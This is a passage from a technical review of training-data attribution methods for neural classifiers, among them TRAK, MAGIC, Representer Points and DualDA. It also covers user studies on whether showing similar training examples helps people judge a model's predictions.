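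The sum runs over the examples used in later training steps, and each one with a similar gradient subtracts from $v^*$. In a crowded part of latent space, a training example can therefore be very close to the test input but have little influence of its own, even though the group it belongs to has a lot.

The prediction may also change simply because removing the most similar examples shifts the class balance. Most of the top 500 examples for a positive sentence are probably positive too. If about half the training set is positive, removing them takes away one in seven positive examples, which by itself makes the positive class less probable. Removing examples at random doesn't control for this, because it takes equally from both classes. A better control would remove 500 random examples with the predicted label.

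### Embedding baselines on images

Two influential papers on image classifiers reached a less favourable conclusion about similarity. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained up to 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear regression that predicts a network's output from which training images were present. Each training image's weight in the regression is its attribution score. Because the scores come from retrained networks, they measure counterfactual influence more directly than any method based on a single network does.

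They then looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes retrained networks misclassify a given test image on average. Using the regression weights, they found sets of fewer than 40 images for 20 percent of test images. When they repeated the search with influence functions, TracIn and distance between embeddings, the best of the three needed more than 600 removals per test image to reach 20 percent. The gap is large, but the embeddings came from a single network, while the regression weights were fitted to hundreds of thousands of training runs.

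Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the prediction of retraining into a standard metric, the linear datamodeling score. To compute it for one test input:

1. Draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output $f_j$ for the test input.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, $g_j = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i$.
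4. Take the rank correlation between the outputs $f_j$ and the sums $g_j$.

Suppose training images A, B, C and D have attribution scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2. The subsets AB, AC, BC and BD then have sums of 4, 3, 1 and −1. If networks trained on these subsets give the test image outputs of 2.1, 2.4, 1.5 and 0.9, the sums and outputs rank the subsets in the same order except that AB and AC are swapped, so the rank correlation is 0.8. The final score is the average of this correlation over many test inputs.

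The metric depends on the signs of the attribution scores, but doesn't require them to be on the right scale. With plain embedding similarity, every nearby fox in a subset would raise the predicted output for "wolf". Park and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product in their embedding baseline by $+1$ if the labels matched and $-1$ if they didn't. They also tried the cosine, with similar results. So their baseline included a simple form of the missing class term, but they still judged that methods of this kind were "unable to make meaningful counterfactual predictions" on large networks.

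TRAK approximates the network by a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, compressed by random projection. It applies a standard formula for the effect of removing an example from a logistic regression, then averages over several networks. With 100 networks it scored 0.355 on CIFAR-10.

Park and colleagues also removed top-ranked examples from the training data of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. For each of 100 picture-caption pairs, they removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5 percent of the data, and retrained the model ten times. Removing TRAK's highest-ranked examples lowered the normalised similarity between the picture and its caption by 0.36. Removing the nearest neighbours in CLIP's own latent space lowered it by 0.11, and removing TracIn's choices had no significant effect. For one target, the nearest neighbour, a polar bear, had a negative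 TRAK score. Although CLIP has no fixed classes, a close neighbour can still count against the output being explained, here the link between a picture and a particular caption.

### Neighbours from a model that never saw the labels

In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) challenged these results. They ranked training images with a network trained by MoCo, a self-supervised method that learns from images without labels. They used these rankings to explain the predictions of a separate ResNet-9, trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10. Their scores used neither the ResNet-9's weights nor its outputs.

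For each of 100 test images, they searched for the smallest number of top-ranked images they could remove to make the ResNet-9 misclassify it on average over five training runs. The limit was 1,280 removals:

| Method | Networks trained for the scores | Test images flipped by fewer than 500 removals | Test images flipped by up to 1,280 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo neighbours | 1 | 23% | 55% |
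| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |

Datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks still did better than MoCo neighbours when the top-ranked images were removed. When Singla and colleagues mislabelled those images instead, MoCo did nearly as well as the datamodels. Mislabelling fewer than 30 training images was enough to change the prediction for 47 percent of test images with MoCo, 50 percent with the datamodels and 20 percent with TRAK, even when TRAK used 100 networks.

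Singla and colleagues used similarity to rank only the training images with the same label as the test image, so these results don't show that a score can ignore the class. They describe this restriction as critical, and ranking images from all classes worked less well. The restriction is based on the test image's true label, which is also the predicted class when the network is right.

The filter also makes it easier to change a prediction simply by shrinking the class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 1,280 removals take away about a quarter of the aeroplanes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the choice of embedding mattered even with the filter. Embeddings from MoCo and two other self-supervised methods gave smaller removal sets than those from a network trained on the labels.

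The distance measure also mattered. They trained a linear classifier to separate the test image from all training images of its class, then ranked the training images by distance from the classifier's boundary. This emphasises whatever is unusual about the test image, and it worked better than Euclidean distance.

Neural collapse is a plausible reason why the self-supervised embeddings did better. MoCo uses no labels, so nothing in its training pulls the embeddings of all aeroplanes together. Once the filter has restricted the search to one class, the embeddings are needed only to find the most relevant images within it, and last-layer embeddings did this poorly in the subclass test. Singla and colleagues did not test this explanation.

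They also tried gradient cosine without a class filter, since its formula already favours images with the right label. It did better than the class-filtered supervised embeddings. It changed the predictions for more test images than MoCo did when the limit was below 200 removals, and for fewer when the limit was higher.

On ImageNet, they could flip the predictions for 16 of 30 test images by removing fewer than 130 training images for each, about a tenth of a typical class. TRAK with four networks did much worse. The ImageNet result is less certain than the one for CIFAR-10 because they trained only one network for each removal, so some predictions may have flipped by chance.

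#### What a successful removal explains

Another model's embeddings worked well here, while Sentence-BERT did no better than chance at finding examples of the word-overlap shortcut, because the two tests are about different kinds of influence. Most networks trained on CIFAR-10 probably need similar images to recognise an unusual aeroplane, so any good measure of visual similarity can find those images. The overlap shortcut had little to do with meaning, so embeddings that capture meaning were little help in finding examples of it.

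The MoCo ranking also worked on a second network design, MobileNetV2. There it did better than TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels with 50,000 networks. Both methods' scores came from the original ResNet-9 design. This makes the MoCo ranking useful for finding data that many networks depend on. But it can't explain why two networks trained on the same data disagree about an image, because the ranking is the same for both.

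Singla and colleagues' method did much worse on the linear datamodeling score. They gave their distances a sign according to whether the labels matched and set all but the strongest 5 percent of scores to zero. The method scored 0.08, the same as TRAK with five networks. TRAK with 100 networks scored 0.22, and datamodels scored between 0.24 and 0.56, depending on how many networks they used.

A method can do well at flipping predictions if it finds a few hundred strong proponents, even if it ranks them poorly and identifies no opponents. To predict the outputs of networks trained on random subsets, it must get the relative effects of many examples right, including those that count against the class. Singla and colleagues consider flipping the better guide to usefulness for debugging. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the data behind an error, but doing well at flipping doesn't mean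 that the size of a similarity score reliably measures an example's effect.

### How close other methods now come to retraining

*dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared five computationally demanding methods (influence functions, TracIn, gradient cosine, Representer Points and TRAK) on several neural networks. None did better than chance at predicting the effect of removing a single training example. TRAK best predicted the effects of random subsets.

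Randomness in training is part of the difficulty. If the random seed changes a network's output as much as the choice of subset does, even a perfect prediction of the subset's average effect would correlate at only about 0.71 with the outputs of individual networks. Averaging five networks per subset, as Park and colleagues did, raises this limit to about 0.91. Linear datamodeling scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

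Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed this limit by changing the question. They keep the initial weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness fixed, and ask how this particular network would have turned out with different training data. Each training example $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is removed. If $f(w)$ is the loss on the test input after training with these weights, then

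$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

Earlier influence functions approximate the derivatives from the finished network, while MAGIC computes them exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that the result is a sum of contributions from each training step. Identical training images used at different steps can therefore have different influence, even though their similarity scores are the same.

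When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, and the best earlier method they tested scored 0.25. On a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

The main drawback is that every test input needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took about 15 minutes on a modern graphics card. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning small changes in the weights $w_i$ have steady, predictable effects. Many standard procedures need adjusting first.

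In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten random seeds. MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1 percent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 percent removed. They also reduced the computation by combining many test images in each backward pass. For 500 test images with 1 percent of the data removed, the score was 0.45 with 100 backward passes and 0.34 with 50.

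Neither Ilyas and Engstrom nor Chen and colleagues tested embedding similarity, so there is no direct measurement of how far it falls short of these near-exact estimates. The 0.08 from Singla and colleagues comes from a different set-up and can't be compared with 0.96. A direct comparison would need little extra computation. Chen and colleagues have already computed exact influences for hundreds of test images on ten networks, and computing embedding similarities would take only one pass over the data per network.

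Even a score of 0.96 for random removals doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction when someone removes all of an input's nearest neighbours. If a test image has 500 close neighbours, removing a random 1 percent of the training set takes away about five of them, and the rest can compensate. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its members. This can go wrong in cases like the sentiment model, where removing the 50 nearest examples had no more effect than random removal, but removing 500 lowered the probability by more than half.

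## How can the predicted class be put back into the score?

Near-exact influence estimates depend on the class being explained, but they take more computation than training the network. Several methods that need less computation start from the same embeddings as a similarity search and add some of the class information that the similarity score lacks.

### Filtering by label

The simplest fix is to rank the training examples by similarity as before, then remove those whose label differs from the class being explained. This requires only the stored labels. The lists for "wolf" and "fox" then share no examples, and any list made this way passes the identical class test by construction.

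The filter restores the class but not the sign or the weight. Of the three training photographs in the earlier example, it keeps the wolves C and B, in that order. It drops the fox, A, even though a training step on A would lower the wolf logit the most.

Filtering the neighbours by predicted class does the most harm when the network is wrong. Suppose it classifies a photograph of a fox as a wolf, and the ten nearest training examples are six foxes and four wolves. The unfiltered list would make a reader suspicious. The filter replaces the six foxes with wolves from further down the ranking, so the reader sees ten wolves and the wrong prediction looks well supported. The filter would produce an equally unanimous list for any predicted class with at least ten training examples, even an unrelated one such as "lorry".

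A display could reduce the problem by showing how many nearer examples the filter skipped, or by listing the nearest examples of the second most probable class beside the first list. Another option keeps every example and multiplies its similarity by $+1$ if its label matches the predicted class and by $-1$ otherwise, as Park and colleagues did in their embedding baseline. This restores the sign with almost no extra computation, but it treats all other labels alike. A lorry and a fox at the same distance count equally against "wolf", even if the network never confuses lorries with wolves.

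### Multiplying by the residuals

Gradient cosine does distinguish the lorry from the fox. Suppose the network gives a test photograph 72 percent for wolf, 27 percent for fox and 1 percent for lorry, and we explain "wolf". The residual of a training fox with probabilities $(0.10, 0.90, 0)$ has a cosine of $-1.00$ with the test residual. For a training lorry with probabilities $(0.005, 0.005, 0.99)$, the cosine is $-0.03$. If both are equally similar to the test photograph in latent space, the fox counts about 30 times as strongly against "wolf" as the lorry does.

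Putting the predicted class back into the score takes almost no extra work at the output layer. The score is the cosine between residuals multiplied by the cosine between embeddings, so we only need to store each training example's residual with its embedding. For a ResNet-50 with 50 classes, that adds 50 numbers per example to the embedding's 2,048. To explain another class, we recompute only the test input's residual. With two classes, this reverses the ranking, so the strongest proponents of "wolf" are the strongest opponents of "fox".

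Including the earlier layers takes far more storage. A full ResNet-50 gradient has 25.6 million entries, so the gradients of 30,000 training images would fill about three terabytes. Researchers therefore compress them, which adds noise.

Gradient cosine restores the class and the sign but discards the weight. The gradient dot product keeps the weight, but a few examples with long gradients can dominate the rankings, so Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine. An influence function for the output layer also accounts for the other training examples, but computing it requires the inverse of the curvature matrix. With 50 classes and a 2,048-dimensional embedding, that matrix has about 10 billion entries, so most implementations approximate it.

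### Representer Points

Representer Points, the decomposition by Yeh and colleagues, split the logit itself into one contribution per training example. The split depends on the penalty $\lambda \|W\|^2$ on large output weights. When training with this penalty has converged, the gradient for each class's weight vector is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_{ic}\, h_i + 2\lambda w_c = 0$$

The first term comes from the data, and the second from the penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. Solving for $w_c$ and taking the dot product with the test embedding $h$ gives

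$$s_c = w_c^\top h = \sum_i a_{ic}\, h_i^\top h, \qquad a_{ic} = -\frac{r_{ic}}{2\lambda n}$$

The coefficient $a_{ic}$ makes the similarity specific to a class and gives it a sign and a weight. Without the penalty, the equation would mean only that the training examples' loss gradients sum to zero, and we could not solve it for $w_c$. Yeh and colleagues interpret the coefficient as the example's resistance to shrinking the weights. The proof needs only a zero gradient, so it holds even if training has not found the best possible weights. The layers below the output can have any design.

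When Yeh and colleagues refit the output layer of a finished network, they use the original network's probabilities as targets instead of the labels. If $p_{ic}$ is the original probability and $q_{ic}$ the refitted one, the coefficient becomes

$$a_{ic} = \frac{p_{ic} - q_{ic}}{2\lambda n}$$

When the output layer is refitted to the network's own outputs instead of the labels, the training label no longer appears in the score. The penalty tends to make the refitted network less confident, so a training example usually supports whichever class the original network predicts for it. For example, someone labelled a photograph of a wolf "fox", but the network gives 90 percent for wolf. This photograph counts against "wolf" if the output layer learns from the labels, but probably counts for "wolf" if it learns from the network's outputs.

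For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the refit took about 7 seconds. Scoring the whole training set for one test image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. Influence functions also returned exactly zero for every training image on more than 30 percent of test images. Yeh and colleagues attribute such zeros to the loss, which is almost flat where the network is confident, whereas Representer Points explain the logit.

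#### The same examples for a whole class

In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) independently tested Representer Points and found two faults. When they refitted a CIFAR-10 ResNet using four penalty strengths, from 0.00001 to 0.1, the top three training images for one test image changed each time. With the penalty fixed, four test images with the same predicted class all had the same top three training images, in the same order.

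The second fault has the same cause as the failures of the gradient dot product. A few training examples have such large coefficients and long embeddings that differences between test embeddings hardly affect the ranking, so the explanation describes the class rather than the individual input.

This casts doubt on the most striking example from Yeh and colleagues, in which an antelope is classified as a deer. Their network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the strongest opponents of "antelope" included the same four training images of antelopes labelled as other animals. These four images may well have caused all 12 errors, but if the rankings barely depend on the test image, they would also be among the strongest opponents for antelopes that the network classified correctly. Comparing the errors with correctly classified antelopes would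 help to tell the two explanations apart.

Sui and colleagues propose a version without the refit. They move the output weights slightly away from their trained values, then express the trained weights as the moved weights plus one corrective step. This step is a sum over training examples and includes the inverse curvature. In their examples, the top training images differed between test images of the same class and stayed the same across a 20-fold range of step sizes. This version also found up to 3 percent more mislabelled examples.

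The contributions still add up to the logit, but only because the formula gives every training example an equal share of the logit from the shifted weights. These equal shares don't affect the ranking, which comes from a term very similar to an influence function. The repair therefore loses most of what was distinctive about the decomposition.

### Which forms can such a score take?

*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) argues that this method's form of score, a class-dependent coefficient multiplied by a similarity, follows from a few reasonable conditions. If a training example has no effect on its own prediction, it should have none on any other. If one training example has no effect on a second, the second should have none on the first, provided each affects its own prediction. The product of the effects around any cycle of training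 examples should be the same in both directions. The scores should change continuously with the test input, and a further condition on determinants ensures that the similarity behaves like a dot product.

They prove that scores meeting these conditions must have the form

$$\tau(x, i) = a_i\, K(x_i, x)$$

where $a_i$ does not depend on the test input, and $K$ is a kernel, a similarity function that equals a dot product in some space. They call such scores generalised representers.

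Plain embedding similarity also fits this form if it is measured by the dot product or the cosine. Both are kernels, with $a_i = 1$ for every training example. Negative squared distance does not fit, because it gives every example a score of zero with itself, and in a kernel that would mean the example affects nothing.

Plain similarity fails a separate condition, which is that the scores must add up to the model's output. The similarities of A, B and C add up to 2.77 for every class, but the wolf logit is 5 and the fox logit is 4. For the scores to add up to each class's logit, the coefficients must depend on the class.

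The determinant condition restricts which training examples can be opponents. For a single training example, the determinant is the example's score for itself, which the condition requires to be non-negative. A training image of a fox with a negative coefficient for "wolf" violates this, although the theorem's formula allows negative coefficients. Taken literally, the conditions allow an opponent only where the kernel is negative. A dot product of embeddings with no negative entries, such as those of a ResNet-50, is never negative.

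The theorem doesn't specify which coefficient and kernel to use. Influence functions use the residual as the coefficient and a kernel built from gradients and the inverse curvature. Tsai and colleagues also propose a new coefficient, the sum of the example's residuals over all the training steps that used it, weighted by the learning rate. With this coefficient, photograph C would get credit for what the network learned from it early on, even though its residual is almost zero after training.

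They tested the options on small networks with two classes. For each test input, they removed up to 10 percent of the training data, starting with the strongest opponents, and retrained. If the scores are right, the output being explained should rise. The table gives the average rise:

| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
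| Representer Points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Embedding dot product, tracked coefficients | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Full-gradient kernel, tracked coefficients | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |

Representer Points and the method in the row below it use the same similarity and differ only in their coefficients. Tracking the residuals raised the result on all four datasets and more than doubled it on the two text datasets. Tracking them takes little computation but has to happen during training, so the method can't explain a network that was trained without recording them.

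The full-gradient kernel did even better on all four datasets, although its lead on MNIST was well within the margin of error. This suggests that the output layer alone misses part of the effect. The low figures for influence functions on text are less informative because Tsai and colleagues computed them from only the output layer.

### DualDA

DualDA keeps the decomposition but replaces the output layer with a multiclass support vector machine. Yolcu and colleagues freeze the feature extractor and find new output weights by solving

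$$\min_{W,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{y_i}^\top h_i - w_c^\top h_i \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

for every training example $i$ and every class $c$ other than its label $y_i$. The logit of the label must beat every other logit by at least 1, the margin. An example that falls short by $\xi_i$ adds $\gamma\xi_i$ to the penalty. (The paper writes $C$ for $\gamma$.)

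This choice has some theoretical support. Yolcu and colleagues cite proofs that, for certain networks that can separate the classes, training with cross-entropy also moves towards a solution with the largest possible margin.

Solving the problem produces a number $\alpha_{ic} \ge 0$ for each example and class, which is large if the requirement for that example and class strongly constrains the solution. For each example, these numbers add up to $\gamma$. The weights are then $w_c = \sum_i \lambda_{ic} h_i$, with

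$$\lambda_{ic} = \begin{cases} \gamma - \alpha_{i y_i} & \text{if } c = y_i \\ -\alpha_{ic} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

DualDA's attribution is $\tau_c(x,i) = \lambda_{ic}\, h_i^\top h$, and summing it over the training set gives the support vector machine's logit exactly. The coefficients $\lambda_{ic}$ play the same role as $a_{ic}$ and are unrelated to the penalty strength $\lambda$ in Representer Points. Yolcu and colleagues show that the Representer Points formula becomes DualDA when the support vector machine's loss replaces cross-entropy.

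The exchange makes the scores sparse. An example has a coefficient of zero for every class if the model's output for its label exceeds every other output by more than the margin. If the output for its label falls short of that, the example gets $+\gamma$ for its label, $-\gamma$ for the other class with the highest output, and zero for the rest. Only examples exactly on the margin get values in between. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes falling short of the margin more heavily, so fewer examples have non-zero scores. Representer Points give almost every example some weight because cross-entropy never reaches zero.

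We can compare the methods on the three photographs if we assume that both replacement output layers learn from the labels and reproduce the original logits. The label beats its strongest rival by 0.11 for A, 1.03 for B and 4.60 for C. The scores for "wolf" are then:

| Method | A (fox) | B (wolf) | C (wolf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Label filter | removed | 0.90 | 0.92 |
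| Gradient cosine | −0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Representer Points, in units of $1/(2\lambda n)$ | −0.43 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| DualDA, in units of $\gamma$ | −0.95 | 0 | 0 |

DualDA drops both wolves because they are outside the margin, although B is only just outside it. Sparsity shortens the list, but it also means a typical, easily recognised wolf never appears as a reason for predicting "wolf".

#### The wolf and the foxes again

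The coefficients also help explain the wolf photograph whose strongest opponents were all foxes. A training fox can have a negative coefficient for "wolf" only if the support vector machine classified it as a wolf or came close to doing so. These foxes are therefore hard to tell from wolves, as well as similar to the test photograph. Similarity alone could have ranked the same foxes highly, but they would have counted as support for the prediction.

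Yolcu and colleagues traced each score back to regions of the test photograph using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers to distribute an output over the pixels. For two training wolves with clearly visible faces, the eyes and snout of the test photograph counted in favour of "wolf". For two whose snouts were barely visible, the snout in the test photograph counted against "wolf" or hardly counted at all. Because the scores add up to the logit, their pixel maps add up approximately to the map for the whole prediction, in which the wolf's face counted against "wolf". The individual maps for the foxes help explain this otherwise puzzling result.

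They checked the maps by editing a handwritten 2. Erasing its upper arc lowered the scores of three training digits with a similar arc by about 67 percent on average, and the scores of two digits without such an arc by about 51 percent. The edit changes the test embedding but none of the coefficients, so this experiment tests the similarity part of the score and not the class part.

#### The link to influence functions

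Yolcu and colleagues also give a theorem that lets us interpret the scores causally. If we reduce the weight of training example $i$ in the support vector machine's training problem by a tiny amount and solve it again, then according to the theorem the logits change at a rate equal to the DualDA scores, unless example $i$ lies exactly on the margin. An influence function normally needs the inverse curvature of the training loss. Here the penalty for falling short of the margin is piecewise linear and has no curvature, so the only curvature comes from $\tfrac12\|W\|^2$. Its curvature matrix is the identity, so the influence reduces to a dot product.

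The argument doesn't account for other examples that may lie on the margin, where the penalty has a kink. Take two training wolves with one-entry embeddings of 1 and 0.1, the classes wolf and fox, and $\gamma = 2$. The solution is $w_{\text{wolf}} = 0.5$ and $w_{\text{fox}} = -0.5$, which puts the first wolf exactly on the margin and the second inside it. DualDA attributes $0.3h$ of the wolf logit to the first and $0.2h$ to the second. But the second wolf's true influence is zero, because slightly reducing its weight makes the first wolf's coefficient rise to compensate, which leaves the solution unchanged.

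The equality is therefore guaranteed only when no training example lies exactly on the margin, and support vector machines usually have some that do. The scores still decompose the logit exactly, but they do not always equal the effect of reducing an example's weight.

### How well DualDA performs

Yolcu and colleagues ran further tests on the nine methods from their class test comparison. Three of them, LiSSA, Arnoldi and EK-FAC, approximate influence functions. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on the animal photographs, with 2,000 test images for each. Averaged over all tests, DualDA ranked fourth on MNIST, second on CIFAR-10 and first on the animal photographs.

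To test for shortcuts, they added a mark, such as a small box or a frame, to some training images of one class, so that the network learned to associate the mark with the class. They then added the mark to test images from other classes, kept those that the network now assigned to the marked class, and checked whether each method ranked the marked training images highest. On the animal images, DualDA scored perfectly, Representer Points scored 0.2 and the other methods failed almost completely.

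On MNIST, DualDA failed this test at the three main values of $\gamma$, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$, but got a perfect result at $10^{-9}$. Fewer training images have non-zero scores at the main values, so most of the marked images probably score zero. The comparison didn't include plain embedding similarity, which might also find the marked images if the mark strongly affects the embedding, so we can't tell how much of DualDA's success comes from its class-dependent coefficients.

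DualDA was also good at finding mislabelled training images, which tend to fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of it. On the animals, it found them almost perfectly when $\gamma$ was large. Representer Points did poorly there, although in the original experiment by Yeh and colleagues the method found as many flipped labels as influence functions did. In that experiment, the output layer learned from the flipped labels directly. If the later comparison refitted that layer to the network's outputs instead, the labels would no longer have appeared in the coefficients, which could explain the difference.

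#### Tests that retrain the network

DualDA had the third-highest linear datamodeling score on the animals. Two further tests ranked the training images by the average size of their scores over all test images, ignoring the sign. Yolcu and colleagues retrained the networks on only the top tenth of this ranking, where high accuracy is good, and on only the bottom tenth, where low accuracy is good. The table gives accuracy in percent, with DualDA at its best setting for each column:

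| Method | CIFAR-10, top tenth | CIFAR-10, bottom tenth | Animals, top tenth | Animals, bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualDA | 57 | 29 | 87 | 12 |
| Representer Points | 46 | 68 | 72 | 86 |
| Gradient cosine | 27 | 45 | 82 | 74 |
| TRAK | 38 | 66 | 67 | 86 |
| LiSSA | 69 | 71 | 16 | 9 |

An accuracy of 87 percent from a tenth of the animal photographs is a good result, since training on nearly all of them gives about 93 percent. The 12 percent for the bottom tenth is harder to interpret. As Yolcu and colleagues trained on more of the ranking from the bottom up, a tenth at a time, accuracy rose almost in a straight line: 12, 26, 37, 51, 62, 73, 84 and 94 percent. One would expect this if each step added a few kinds of animal that had been missing entirely.

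Tied scores could cause this pattern. At that setting, many training images probably score exactly zero, and a sorting routine may leave them in their original order, which in many datasets is grouped by class. LiSSA had a similarly steady rise, and was the worst method on the top tenth but the best on the bottom tenth. Low accuracy on the bottom tenth may therefore mean only that some classes were missing. Both tests also ignore the sign and average over all test images, so they give little evidence about whether a class-specific explanation of one prediction is right.

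#### Time and storage

After preparation, DualDA took between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds per test image. On the animal images, LiSSA took 35 minutes per image even when restricted to the output layer, which adds up to almost seven weeks for all 2,000. With preparation included, DualDA was 520 times as fast on these images as the fastest of the three influence approximations.

DualDA is no faster than plain embedding similarity, since both compute one dot product per training example. It also requires training the support vector machine once. This took little time in these experiments, but the standard algorithm is hard to run in parallel, and its worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of training examples. DualDA needs less storage, because it can discard the embeddings of examples with zero coefficients.

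### Does a surrogate explain the original network?

Representer Points and DualDA both decompose the logits of a replacement output layer, so their explanations may not apply to the original network. Sui and colleagues make this objection to Representer Points, and it applies at least as strongly to DualDA, whose support vector machine learns from the labels and never uses the original network's outputs. If the original network classifies a photograph as a wolf and the replacement layer classifies it as a fox, the scores for "wolf" decompose a logit that is not the replacement layer's highest.

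Yolcu and colleagues measure agreement between the original and the replacement by the cosine between their output weights, the average cosine between their logits, and the correlation between their predicted classes. They report high agreement for both methods on all three datasets. When they made Representer Points as sparse as DualDA by setting the smallest coefficients to zero, agreement fell sharply, so the support vector machine's sparsity can't be added afterwards without reducing agreement.

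Even when average agreement is high, the replacement can disagree with the original model on individual inputs, especially near class boundaries, where people most want explanations. A user can check for this by comparing the two models' logits on the input in question. Choosing $\gamma$ is also difficult, because the replacements with high agreement don't always give good results. Agreement was mostly highest at $10^{-3}$, but at that value DualDA failed the shortcut test on MNIST, and the setting that passed was a million times smaller.

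Even perfect agreement would not determine which training examples should get credit. If two training photographs have identical embeddings, coefficients of 1 and 0 produce the same weights as 0.5 and 0.5. Different coefficients can also produce the same weights whenever there are more training examples than embedding entries, as with 30,000 photographs and 2,048 entries. Tsai and colleagues prove that all these sets of coefficients give the same output for every input. The choice of loss and penalty selects one set, which may partly explain why Sui and colleagues got different top images at different penalty strengths.

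The agreement measures also concern only the output layer. Both methods take the embeddings as given, so they don't measure a training example's effect on the earlier layers, such as helping them learn to detect a snout.

Several groups have tested Representer Points, and the results, including those from the retraining tests by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, are mixed. The DualDA results given here, however, come from its developers, who also designed two of the tests.

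## Do similar examples help people judge a prediction?

An exact decomposition of a logit may not help someone decide whether a prediction is right. Researchers test whether similar examples help by showing people a prediction alongside training examples and recording what they decide. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how such experiments measure reliance, separates accuracy from over-reliance, which means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means overruling it when it is right. Trust is a different measure, usually a questionnaire rating, and people can come to trust a system more while making worse decisions with it.

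### Examples that convince

*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003) compared two ways of explaining a system's predictions of blood-alcohol levels: similar past cases and rules. The cases scored significantly better. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) describe the result as showing that cases are more convincing than rules "in some domains", though a convincing explanation is useful only if the prediction is right.

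In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) looked at right and wrong predictions separately. In three studies, people judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits, with or without the nearest training examples, at error rates from 3 to 60 percent. The examples affected only people's judgments of the errors, which they rated as less incorrect. The examples did not improve trust, which fell as the error rate rose, starting at about 3 percent. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same pattern in two experiments with 349 people, but these probably overlap with the three studies, so they are not independent confirmation.

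Rating an error as less incorrect can be reasonable. If a network classifies a sloppy 4 as a 9, and the nearest training examples are 9s with the same shape, the user learns that the error was understandable. But this leniency is a drawback if the user's job is to catch errors.

### Neighbours from one class or from five

In *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the class of the examples matters. They showed 30 photographs of birds to each of 60 lay users recruited from their institution. Each photograph came with the network's predicted species and five training images, and the user had to accept or reject the prediction.

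For 33 users, all five images were nearest neighbours from the predicted species. The other 27 saw the nearest image from each of the five species to which the network gave the highest probabilities. In both groups, the images were chosen by Euclidean distance between embeddings. The photographs came from a pool of 300 that the network had classified correctly and 300 that it had misclassified.

| | Five images of the predicted species | One image from each of five species |
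|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Right predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

Users who saw training images of only the predicted species accepted more than three quarters of the wrong predictions. When a network confuses two similar birds, the training images of the wrong species closest to the photograph tend to look very much like it, and a user who has never seen the right species has nothing better to compare the photograph with.

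The second group accepted fewer predictions than the first, but the drop was larger for wrong predictions (35 percent) than for right ones (12 percent). One reason is that the right answer was usually on the screen. The bird classifier ranked the true species first for 86 percent of test images and in its top five for 97 percent, so about four out of five of its errors had the true species in second to fifth place. Users still accepted half of the wrong predictions.

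The ten-point gain in overall accuracy depends on how many errors the users saw. By chance, the first group saw slightly more wrong predictions than the second. If each group had seen equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the gain would be about eight points. More importantly, the network gets only 11.4 percent of the bird test set wrong. If users behaved the same way at that error rate, the first group would be right about 83 percent of the time and the second about 76 percent. Someone who accepted every prediction would be right 88.6 percent of the time.

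By the same arithmetic, showing several classes leads to more correct decisions only if the network is wrong more than about 29 percent of the time. It can still be the better choice for a more accurate network, such as one with an error rate of 11.4 percent, if accepting a wrong prediction does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These figures assume that people would be just as suspicious of a more reliable network, which is unlikely because they would see it fail less often.

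Other studies oversample errors too. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) showed people three nearest neighbours for each handwritten digit, and 43 percent of the classifications were wrong. Oversampling makes over-reliance easier to measure, but the overall accuracies don't apply to ordinary use.

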